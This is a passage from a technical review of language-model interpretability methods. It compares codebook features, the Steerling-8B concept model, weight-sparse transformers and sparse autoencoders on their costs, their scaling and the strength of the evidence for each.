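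Madsen and colleagues suggest that the concept module holds back small models more than large ones, which is a more likely explanation for this than added concepts eventually improving predictions. The list of concepts stays the same size as the rest of the network grows, so the module makes up about 89% of the parameters in their smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. A codebook with a fixed number of codes per head benefits less from scale, since a larger model usually has more heads and therefore more codebooks.

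The evidence covers a narrower range of compute than the conclusion suggests. The ordinary models used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations and the small concept models between 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10²⁰, so the two ranges overlap by only a factor of ten. The claim spans three orders of magnitude only if it includes Steerling-8B, which used 7.6 × 10²² operations, 760 times the largest budget for the ordinary models. Madsen and colleagues did not train an 8-billion-parameter model without concepts for comparison.

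They predicted from the small concept models that Steerling-8B's loss would be 2.61. It was 2.72, which means the probability of the right token was typically about 10% lower than predicted. This is a reasonable forecast for a much larger model, and it suggests that the method doesn't break down at larger sizes. The comparison doesn't measure how much the concepts worsen performance at 8 billion parameters.

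### Whether interpretability improves with size

Madsen and colleagues also report that larger models became more interpretable on the four measures they chose. Training directly targets three of these measures: L_concept, L_indep and, through L_rec, the concepts' share of the output. Improvement on these three with more compute isn't surprising, since larger models generally optimize their training losses better.

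Steerling-8B's L_concept of 0.002 is also hard to interpret, because it is averaged over all 33,732 concepts, almost all of which are absent from any given passage. If each passage has about eight labels, as in the evaluation of the labelling model, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would have a loss of about 0.0023. The reported value therefore isn't evidence that Steerling-8B detects concepts well. A measure restricted to the concepts the model ranks highest would be more informative.

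The remaining measure is better evidence because training on the small models did not target it directly. For each named concept, the researchers took the tokens whose scores it raises most and asked a language model to rate how well they matched the concept's name. The average rating rose with compute and reached 3.77 out of 5 for Steerling-8B after mid-training, close to the predicted 3.87. A rating of 4 means most of the tokens fit, so the vectors of named concepts usually push the output towards suitable words.

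### Standing against other models

Steerling-8B's average scores are above or near those of the weakest models in the comparison and well below those of the strongest. The base scores are averages over seven tests, and the instruction-tuned scores are averages over six, some of which are different.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
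| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues emphasize that the base version comes within about 10% of the other models' average, even though those models used 2 to 16 times more compute. But after instruction tuning, it is about 26% below their average. The other models are also all old by 2026 standards.

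The table can't isolate the effect of the concepts, because the models differ in data, compute and architecture. Some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses clearly had causes other than the concepts. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell during the second half of pretraining, when the training schedule masked too much of each text. The score rose by 17 percentage points after mid-training, which used lighter masking and more mathematics and code.

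### Steering with named concepts

To steer Steerling-8B, a user picks a concept by name, and the software adds that concept's vector to the hidden state at every masked position, from a chosen layer onwards. This resembles ordinary steering with an extracted direction, except that the direction is part of the model's weights.

The researchers tested 72 randomly chosen concepts, a fairer sample than the hand-picked topics in the codebook experiments. A language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for how well it read. The harmonic mean combines the two ratings and is low if either one is.

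| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After mid-training, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting but produced worse text, so prompting had the better combined score. Even after mid-training, steering only roughly matched the score prompting achieved on the earlier model.

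Before mid-training, about a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how strongly the researchers added the concepts' vectors. Having a named concept on the path to the output was therefore not enough to make the model controllable. Madsen and colleagues partly fixed this in four short phases, in which they added concept vectors to the hidden states and trained the model to activate the matching concepts and produce their characteristic words.

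This is useful for control, but it limits what we can learn from the steering results. A model trained to write about football when someone adds the football vector will do so, whatever role that vector plays without steering. The better test of a label would be to remove a concept that is active when the model runs normally and check whether the output changes as expected from the label.

### A test on small models

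*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) includes two tests of this design. The tests are not fully independent, because Madsen and colleagues thank Barbiero for feedback on their manuscript, and Barbiero and colleagues compare the design with one of their own.

They trained five small GPT-2-style models on text based on TinyStories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. The one that predicted tokens from named concepts alone had more than ten times the perplexity of the ordinary language model. Adding a residual closed most of this gap, both in a copy of the Steerling design and in the researchers' own model. All the concept models still detected their concepts accurately, which is some of the evidence that Steerling-8B's reported L_concept doesn't provide.

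In their own design, a predictor F learns to predict tokens from the concepts c alone. A residual r then learns only what is missing, from the loss

L(sg[F(c)] + r, y)

where y is the correct token and sg is the stop-gradient, which prevents the residual from affecting how F learns. Steerling has no such barrier, so its residual could take over work that the concepts might have done. The new design had the lowest perplexity of the concept models. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design. But when they switched off the residual, perplexity rose to about the level of the concept-only model. The full model's fluency therefore still came from the part without names.

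They also changed concepts and measured the effect on the next token. The effect was weakest in the Steerling copy, but the comparison is uneven because they added vectors to the Steerling copy's early layers and changed activations directly in the other models. The Steerling copy responded well when they steered whole groups of related concepts. Suppressing a group reduced the probability of its words almost to zero, and adding it raised that probability about as high as in the concept-only model.

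For Steerling-8B itself, they measured how many named concepts a prediction depends on by comparing the effect of small input changes on the hidden state with their effect on the most active concepts. About 500 concepts accounted for nearly all of the dependence. Because the calculation left out the discovered concepts, this result shows how concentrated the dependence on named concepts is, not how much of the whole prediction they explain. Five hundred concepts are also too many for a person to check at each token, and limiting the model to 16 made its predictions worse.

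### Sparse weights

Another approach removes most of the connections between neurons and uses neither codes nor labels. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained GPT-2-style models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

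They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. To find it, they froze as many neurons and other small parts as possible at their average values while keeping the task loss low. The circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with a similar pretraining loss.

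The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the type of closing mark.

A circuit that counts nested brackets suggests that readable features need not be discrete. An attention head averages an open-bracket signal over the preceding text, and the size of the average represents how deeply the current list is nested. A later head compares this value with a threshold to choose between one closing bracket and two. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The sparse model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability.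 Understanding a graded quantity thus let the researchers predict a new error, which is a harder test than labelling the texts where a feature is active.

The circuits cover a few hand-picked tasks, so they don't show how much of a sparse model people could understand. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, sampled single weights from the MLP blocks instead. They set each weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for those positions. On new text, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. For a rule to count as good, this had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect, and restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%.

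This worked reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues. In a pair of models with the same architecture and training text, it worked for 9.6% of the nonzero weights in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. The matched pair is the better comparison, and sparsity clearly helped. But even in the sparse models, at least 85% of the nonzero weights had no short rule that passed.

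Training with sparse weights does seem hard to scale. In a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has both smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They describe such models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The 16-fold advantage comes from comparing models with equal loss rather than equal compute.

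### A constraint only during training

Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues object that codebooks slow inference and that the evidence for readable codes is mainly qualitative. Their self-ablating transformers are meant to add no overhead at inference. During training, only the k most relevant neurons and attention units stay active. After training, they remove this constraint and run the model like any other transformer.

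Small self-ablating models trained on TinyStories developed more specialized neurons and more compact circuits, but became less sparse overall. They could become less sparse because nothing limits the number of active neurons after training. A self-ablating model gains speed but loses a codebook's guarantee that inactive features contribute exactly zero.

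## Built-in codes and sparse autoencoders compared

Adding a codebook changes the model so that the list of active codes is complete at that point in the network, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves the model unchanged but gives a list of active features that is nearly always incomplete. Most arguments for and against each method follow from this difference.

### Which network the features describe

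Codebook training replaces the model a researcher wanted to understand with a different and often slightly weaker one, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a company wants to know why its chatbot gave a user false medical advice. A codebook version might give correct advice or make the same mistake for a different reason. An SAE trained on the chatbot's hidden states at least describes the network that gave the advice.

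The objection does not apply if people use the codebook model itself, because the codes then describe the network that produces the output. This is the strongest argument for built-in features. Gao and colleagues argue in their survey that post-hoc tools approximate a model's computation, whereas an intrinsic design makes the explanation part of it. But a company would have to give every user the weaker model before knowing whether anyone will need the explanation.

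A codebook model could also help researchers form hypotheses about the original model. It starts from the original's weights, so many of the original's mechanisms may survive the finetuning, though Tamkin and colleagues did not measure how many do. One could check, for a given task, whether the same attention heads matter in both models and whether both make the same errors. Where the models agree, researchers could draw hypotheses from the codes and test them in the original.

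Even an SAE trained on the right network can give worse results if it learns from the wrong text. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had released SAEs for chat versions of its Gemma models, trained on the chat models' hidden states as they processed ordinary pretraining text rather than real conversations. In a March 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team found that training on the models' own replies gave better results in their tests. Fixing this problem takes much less compute than fixing a model that has changed, since only the SAE needs more training.

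### What each method leaves out

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, directly measured how much of the hidden state SAEs fail to reproduce. They inserted an SAE after each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE had about 16,000 features, of which roughly 100 were active per token. The share of variance the SAEs failed to explain ranged from 6% at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22. The prompts were short tasks such as sums and multiple-choice questions, so the figures could differ for ordinary text.

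Unexplained variance doesn't measure how much the missing part of a hidden state matters to the model. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Raising the target number of active features from 80 to 160 hardly changed the variance explained, but it improved the model's predictions when the reconstructions replaced the real hidden states. The extra features apparently recovered small parts of the state that later layers use.

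Smith and colleagues found more direct evidence that SAEs lose useful information. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, to detect harmful requests. On new kinds of prompt, a probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions did significantly worse than one trained on the original hidden states.

The missing part also complicates experiments. Suppose a hidden state h is (3, 1) and the SAE reconstructs it as (2.5, 0.6), which leaves an error e of (0.5, 0.4). One feature contributes (1, 0), and a researcher wants to switch it off. Passing on the edited reconstruction, (1.5, 0.6), would remove the error as well, so any change in the output might have nothing to do with the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), therefore recommends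 an edit that keeps the error:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here z and z′ are the feature activations before and after the edit, and D holds the feature directions. In the example, h′ is (2, 1). The edit removes only the feature's own contribution, so the error still reaches the later layers. If the output doesn't change, the model may not use the concept, or it may have used information about the concept that remains in the error.

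A codebook avoids this problem at its own location because it passes on no such error. Removing a code removes exactly that code's vector from the head's output.

The codes in a codebook model don't cover the parts without codebooks, such as the MLP blocks of the 410-million-parameter model that Tamkin and colleagues interpreted. That model's codebooks cover the attention outputs exactly and the MLP outputs not at all, while an SAE on the residual stream covers both imperfectly. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the codebook model's output comes from the codes and how much from the MLP blocks. One could add up their direct contributions to each token score separately, much as Steerling-8B's developers did for concepts and residual. Until someone does, we can't say which method leaves out more.

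With either method, an inactive feature doesn't show that its concept is absent. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe *absorption*, in which a specialized feature also carries the information of a broader one. For example, a feature for months might stay off at "December" because a feature for Christmas already conveys the month. In a codebook, a code can also stay off because the model always picks exactly k codes. If k is 8, a month code that ranks ninth is inactive even if the text mentions a month.

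### What each method costs

A codebook permanently worsens a model's predictions. In the 24-layer WikiText model, it raised the loss from 2.41 to 2.74. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) affects predictions only during *splicing*, when researchers replace the model's hidden states with the SAE's reconstructions and run the rest of the model on them.

How much splicing worsens the model's predictions shows how well the features account for what the model does. Ordinary SAE training penalizes errors whether or not they affect the output. End-to-end training also requires the spliced model's predictions to match the original's. This takes about four times as much compute, because the language model has to run throughout SAE training. The difference is far larger if researchers could otherwise reuse the same recorded states for several SAEs.

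Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that a short period of such training at the end is enough. He trained SAEs in the usual way, then used the following loss for the last 25 million tokens:

L = ½(‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL)

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. KL measures how far the spliced model's predictions are from the original's, and α rescales it in every batch so that both terms have the same size. If the reconstruction error is 4 and the KL term is 0.02, α is 200. Without this rescaling, the reconstruction error would dominate the loss.

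The extra step reduced the rise in loss from splicing by 20–50% on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. At most sparsity levels, it matched or beat full end-to-end training on the same amount of data, though it did worse with only 20 active features. It took about half the time.

Karvonen also tried adapting the language model to a fixed SAE by training small matrices added to the model. This method is closer to codebook training and achieved most of the same improvement. Combining the two methods added little, so both probably correct the same errors. A tiny adjustment to the SAE alone gave more than half of the benefit.

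Karvonen inserted one SAE at a time, while the 24-layer codebook model had codebooks in every layer, so small errors could accumulate. SAEs also start from a better reconstruction because their features can vary in strength. These differences could explain why Karvonen's result differs from the codebook results, where accuracy was far lower if the rest of the network stayed frozen. They also make it unfair to compare a codebook model's loss with the loss from splicing in one SAE.

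A smaller increase in the model's loss when an SAE is spliced in doesn't guarantee better features. Karvonen's results on SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, were mixed. For SAEs with a sparsity penalty, the extra training made it easier to find single features that matched known concepts, but harder to remove a misleading cue from a classifier by switching features off. The blog post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly reports that lower reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

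Codebook models and SAEs train on similar numbers of tokens. The 24-layer codebook model trained on about 490 million, and Karvonen puts a typical SAE at 250 million to 5 billion. Codebook training updates the whole language model, which takes more memory and compute per token, but it produces codes for every layer at once. Once trained, the codebook model has to compute its codes for every token it writes and runs at roughly half speed or less, whereas an SAE adds computation only when someone wants to read the features.

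### How far each has scaled

SAEs have worked on far larger models. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied them to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the SAE was trained only on text. The researchers could also steer the model by changing features.

The share of dead features in these SAEs rose with size, from about 2% in the SAE with 1 million features to 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. The largest therefore had about 12 million live features, around four times as many as the middle one, though it was eight times the size. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead features. They also wrote that their set of features was incomplete and that they lacked rigorous ways to check whether the features captured the model's computations.

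By 2026, SAEs for open models covered many layers and components. For example, He and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, but only on the residual stream of layers 0 to 8 in Qwen3-8B. Other groups have released similar collections for the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, so researchers can often download an SAE instead of training one.

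In the Qwen3 results, SAEs on attention outputs damaged the model's predictions more than SAEs on MLP outputs, whereas MLP codebooks did worse than attention codebooks. A likely reason is that Tamkin and colleagues gave each attention head its own codebook, which had to represent only 64 numbers, while He and colleagues used one SAE for the combined output of all heads.

No codebook language model has more than 410 million parameters, but this doesn't show that the method fails on larger models. Many research groups could easily finetune a codebook model with a few billion parameters on half a billion tokens. The results would show whether the penalty shrinks with model size, as Steerling-8B's developers report for their concepts, or grows with the number of layers.

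### Scores that a random network can match

Researchers cannot inspect millions of features by hand, so they mostly rely on automatic scores of how well a written explanation predicts a feature's activity. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether a high score requires the network to have learned anything.

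They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also made several untrained versions of each model. One was the model before any training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, either everywhere or everywhere except in the embedding and output matrices. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random embedding at each position, even when the same token repeated.

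They used the fuzzing test to score 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. Features from the trained and random networks often scored about equally well. When each occurrence of a token was given a new random embedding, scores fell nearly to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was larger in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer model.

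A network with random weights still gives each word a fairly consistent hidden state, so a sparse autoencoder can find a direction for "August", and the explanation "the word August" will predict that feature's activations almost perfectly. The feature is real and readable, but it comes from the text rather than from anything the network learned.

The features did differ in how many tokens they responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy

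H = −Σ pₜ ln pₜ

where pₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that responds only to "August" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to all twelve months has an entropy of ln 12, about 2.5. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In the random models it was usually lower and did not rise in this way.

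Tamkin and colleagues did not run this control on their codebooks. Their ablations include a model with random starting weights, but they then trained it. A proper control would freeze a random transformer, fit codebooks to its activations and label the codes the same way. Their frozen-model ablations already used the necessary training procedure.

The random-network control would matter more for some codes than for others. Many of the published examples respond to particular words, such as years since 2000 or names that start with B. A random network might well produce codes for single words. It could even produce a code for all months if it kept the trained embeddings, because these probably already place the months close together. The topic codes are harder to explain this way, because switching them on made the model write about football or video games, which an untrained network can't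 do. The same applies to SAE features that successfully steer a model. These steering results are little evidence about the many codes and features that nobody has tested in this way.

Most of the evidence for what codes mean is weak by the standards of Lamsiyah and colleagues. They count a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples where the feature is active, and as moderately supported if it predicts activity on new examples, both positive and negative. Stronger support requires testing the label on difficult counterexamples and checking that it doesn't fit similar features equally well. Automatic scores usually give SAE features moderate support. The comparison between codes and regular expressions gives similar support to a few hand-picked codes.

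### Whether an intervention finds the model's own mechanism

Steering can also mislead even when it works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample in which an edit changes a model's answer through a route the model does not normally use.

For example, suppose the first number of a hidden state is 1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones, but later layers read only the second number, which is always 0 in normal use. A researcher takes the state of a negative text, (−1, 0), and moves it along the direction (1, 1) until its component in that direction equals that of a positive text's state, (1, 0). The result is (0, 1). The output changes because the second number is no longer 0, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model uses this direction to represent sentiment.

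A codebook offers some protection against this. Whenever a code is active, the model adds its entire vector, so switching the code on gives the later layers something they already received in training. For example, the state swaps in the finite-state machine replaced one code with another that the model uses in the same place. The protection is weaker when the new code appears with codes it doesn't normally accompany, and weaker still when eight copies of one code fill a head.

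Activating a sparse autoencoder feature at a strength taken from real text is comparable to switching on a code, but activating it at a much larger strength is not.

### Usefulness compared with simpler methods

Even a feature with a clear meaning may have no practical advantage. Smith and colleagues tested SAEs on detecting requests for harmful help, a task that matters to AI companies. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and trained their classifiers on about 4,000 prompts. To make the task harder, they wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, texts designed to make a model ignore its safety training, and made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for instance by asking only how many words a harmful request contained. The final test used different datasets, jailbreaks and harmless variations.

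Linear probes on the hidden states were nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A classifier with one SAE feature could not fit the training data, and one with about 20 features did well on similar prompts but clearly worse on the new ones. Finetuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. The researchers had expected SAEs to have an advantage here, because a classifier that depends on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

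After this and several other disappointing results on SAEs, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. It still considered SAEs useful for exploration, since they had helped it notice, for example, that harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant formatting. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could detect such problems about as well. The paper did not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

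In the comments on the DeepMind report, Sam Marks objected that the experiment tested the wrong claim. Even an SAE that split hidden states perfectly into human concepts might not give a better classifier, because a classifier doesn't necessarily generalize better when it uses few concepts. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the features and decide which ones the classifier may use. He and his colleagues had done this to remove a gender shortcut from a classifier of short biographies, without any data that separated gender from the right answer. He acknowledged that deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on that task, which weakened the evidence.

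A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs, because classifiers using their features should at least have come close if the SAEs had found the right concepts. Marks's objection is convincing for the classifiers restricted to a few features, but it doesn't explain why a probe that could use the whole reconstruction also did worse. In the second case, the SAE had lost relevant information.

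Results on steering show a similar pattern. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a benchmark in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to answer in a chosen language. One method took the average difference between hidden states for different languages and added it to the model's states. It scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the same procedure with SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the gap may not come entirely from the SAE. Still, the first method is a strong and simple alternative to steering with features.

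SAE features had a clearer advantage over neurons in the circuit experiments of Li and Subramani. For each of six tasks, they identified the neurons or SAE features that mattered most in each prompt, then kept those that recurred in at least half of the prompts. The feature circuits averaged 226 features and the neuron circuits 2,242 neurons, about ten times as many, and removing either kind hurt performance on the task by a similar amount. But the feature circuits covered on average only 17% of the features that mattered in a single prompt, compared with 9% for neurons, so most of what the model used still varied from one prompt to the next.

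Researchers have not run comparable tests on codebooks. Tamkin and colleagues expected discrete codes to help find circuits, but did not test this in their models.

Codebooks could have a real advantage in explaining a linear probe. If every head and MLP block has a codebook, the hidden state h is the sum of the token's embedding and the active codes. A probe with weights w then has the score

w · h = w · (embedding) + Σ w · cⱼ

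where each cⱼ is an active code's contribution to the residual stream. A researcher could use the accurate dense probe and still see exactly how much each code adds to its score, with no reconstruction error. In the fully discrete finite-state-machine model, the sum has 21 terms: 20 codes and the embedding. In the 24-layer WikiText model, it would have 3,072 codes as well as 24 dense MLP outputs, which no one could read in full. The explanation would also only be as useful as the labels on the codes.

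### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have trained both a codebook and an SAE on the same base model and compared their features at equal loss. In the closest comparisons, Yu and colleagues compared post-hoc codes with SAE features, and Quirke and colleagues compared on/off features with graded ones. Both groups used frozen models, so neither tested what happens when the model itself trains with the codes.

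Researchers could run such a study by finetuning two copies of Pythia-410M on WikiText-103, one with codebooks on its attention heads and one without. They would train an SAE for each head of the ordinary copy, insert all the SAEs at once, and adjust the number of active features until both models had the same loss. They would then compare the two sets of features on concepts chosen in advance, on a random sample of features, and in steering.

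The result would depend on what else the researchers held equal. Because SAE features also carry information in how strongly they activate, an SAE would probably reach the same loss with fewer active features. It would then look sparser, even though each feature could be harder to interpret.

The codebook model can also be compared with a smaller ordinary model, without any splicing. The ordinary Pythia-160M has almost the same loss on WikiText-103 as the codebook model with 410 million parameters. Someone willing to accept that loss could use the smaller model with an SAE, which would also run faster. To justify the larger model, the codebook would have to offer more readable codes, more reliable steering or a more complete account of the computation.

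### The cases side by side

The table lists the main methods that use codes or compete with them. "Discovered" means training determined the features and people labelled them afterwards, if at all. "Named" means people or a language model fixed the meanings before the main model was trained.

| Method | Language model | Feature values | Meanings | Largest model | Causal test of the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
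| Codebook features (Tamkin and colleagues) | Finetuned with the codes | On/off | Discovered | 410M | Swapped state codes; steered topics |
| VQLC (Yu and colleagues) | Frozen | One code per token | Discovered | 7B | Removed concept directions at the last layer |
| CLVQ-VAE (Garg and colleagues) | Frozen | One code per token | Discovered | Llama, 32 layers | Removed code directions, but measured a separate probe |
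| Integer codes for circuits (O'Neill) | Frozen | One code per component | Discovered | GPT-2 small | Tested whole layers, not codes |
| Codes for measuring planning (Ustaomeroglu and colleagues) | Frozen | One code per state or prompt | Discovered, unlabelled | About the size of GPT-2 small | None |
| Binary SAEs and transcoders (Quirke and colleagues) | Frozen | On/off | Discovered | 1.7B | Switched off groups of features |
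| ConceptLM (Liu and colleagues) | Trained with the codebooks | Graded mixtures | Discovered, unlabelled | 8B | None for individual codes |
| ConceptLM's successor (*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report*) | Trained with the codebooks | Graded mixtures | Discovered, unlabelled | 8.9B | None for individual codes |
| Codes for reasoning (Chang and colleagues) | Finetuned to write the codes | One code per step | Discovered, decoded into text | 4B | Cut the series short; changed no single code |
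| Steerling-8B (Madsen and colleagues) | Trained with the concepts | Graded | Named and discovered | 8B | Steered with 72 named concepts |
| Weight-sparse transformers (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues) | Trained with sparse weights | Graded | Discovered | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Froze everything outside a circuit |
| SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton and colleagues) | Frozen | Graded | Discovered | Size undisclosed | Steered with selected features |
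| SAEs on Qwen3 (He and colleagues) | Frozen | Graded | Discovered | 8B, layers 0–8 only | Steered towards refusing requests |
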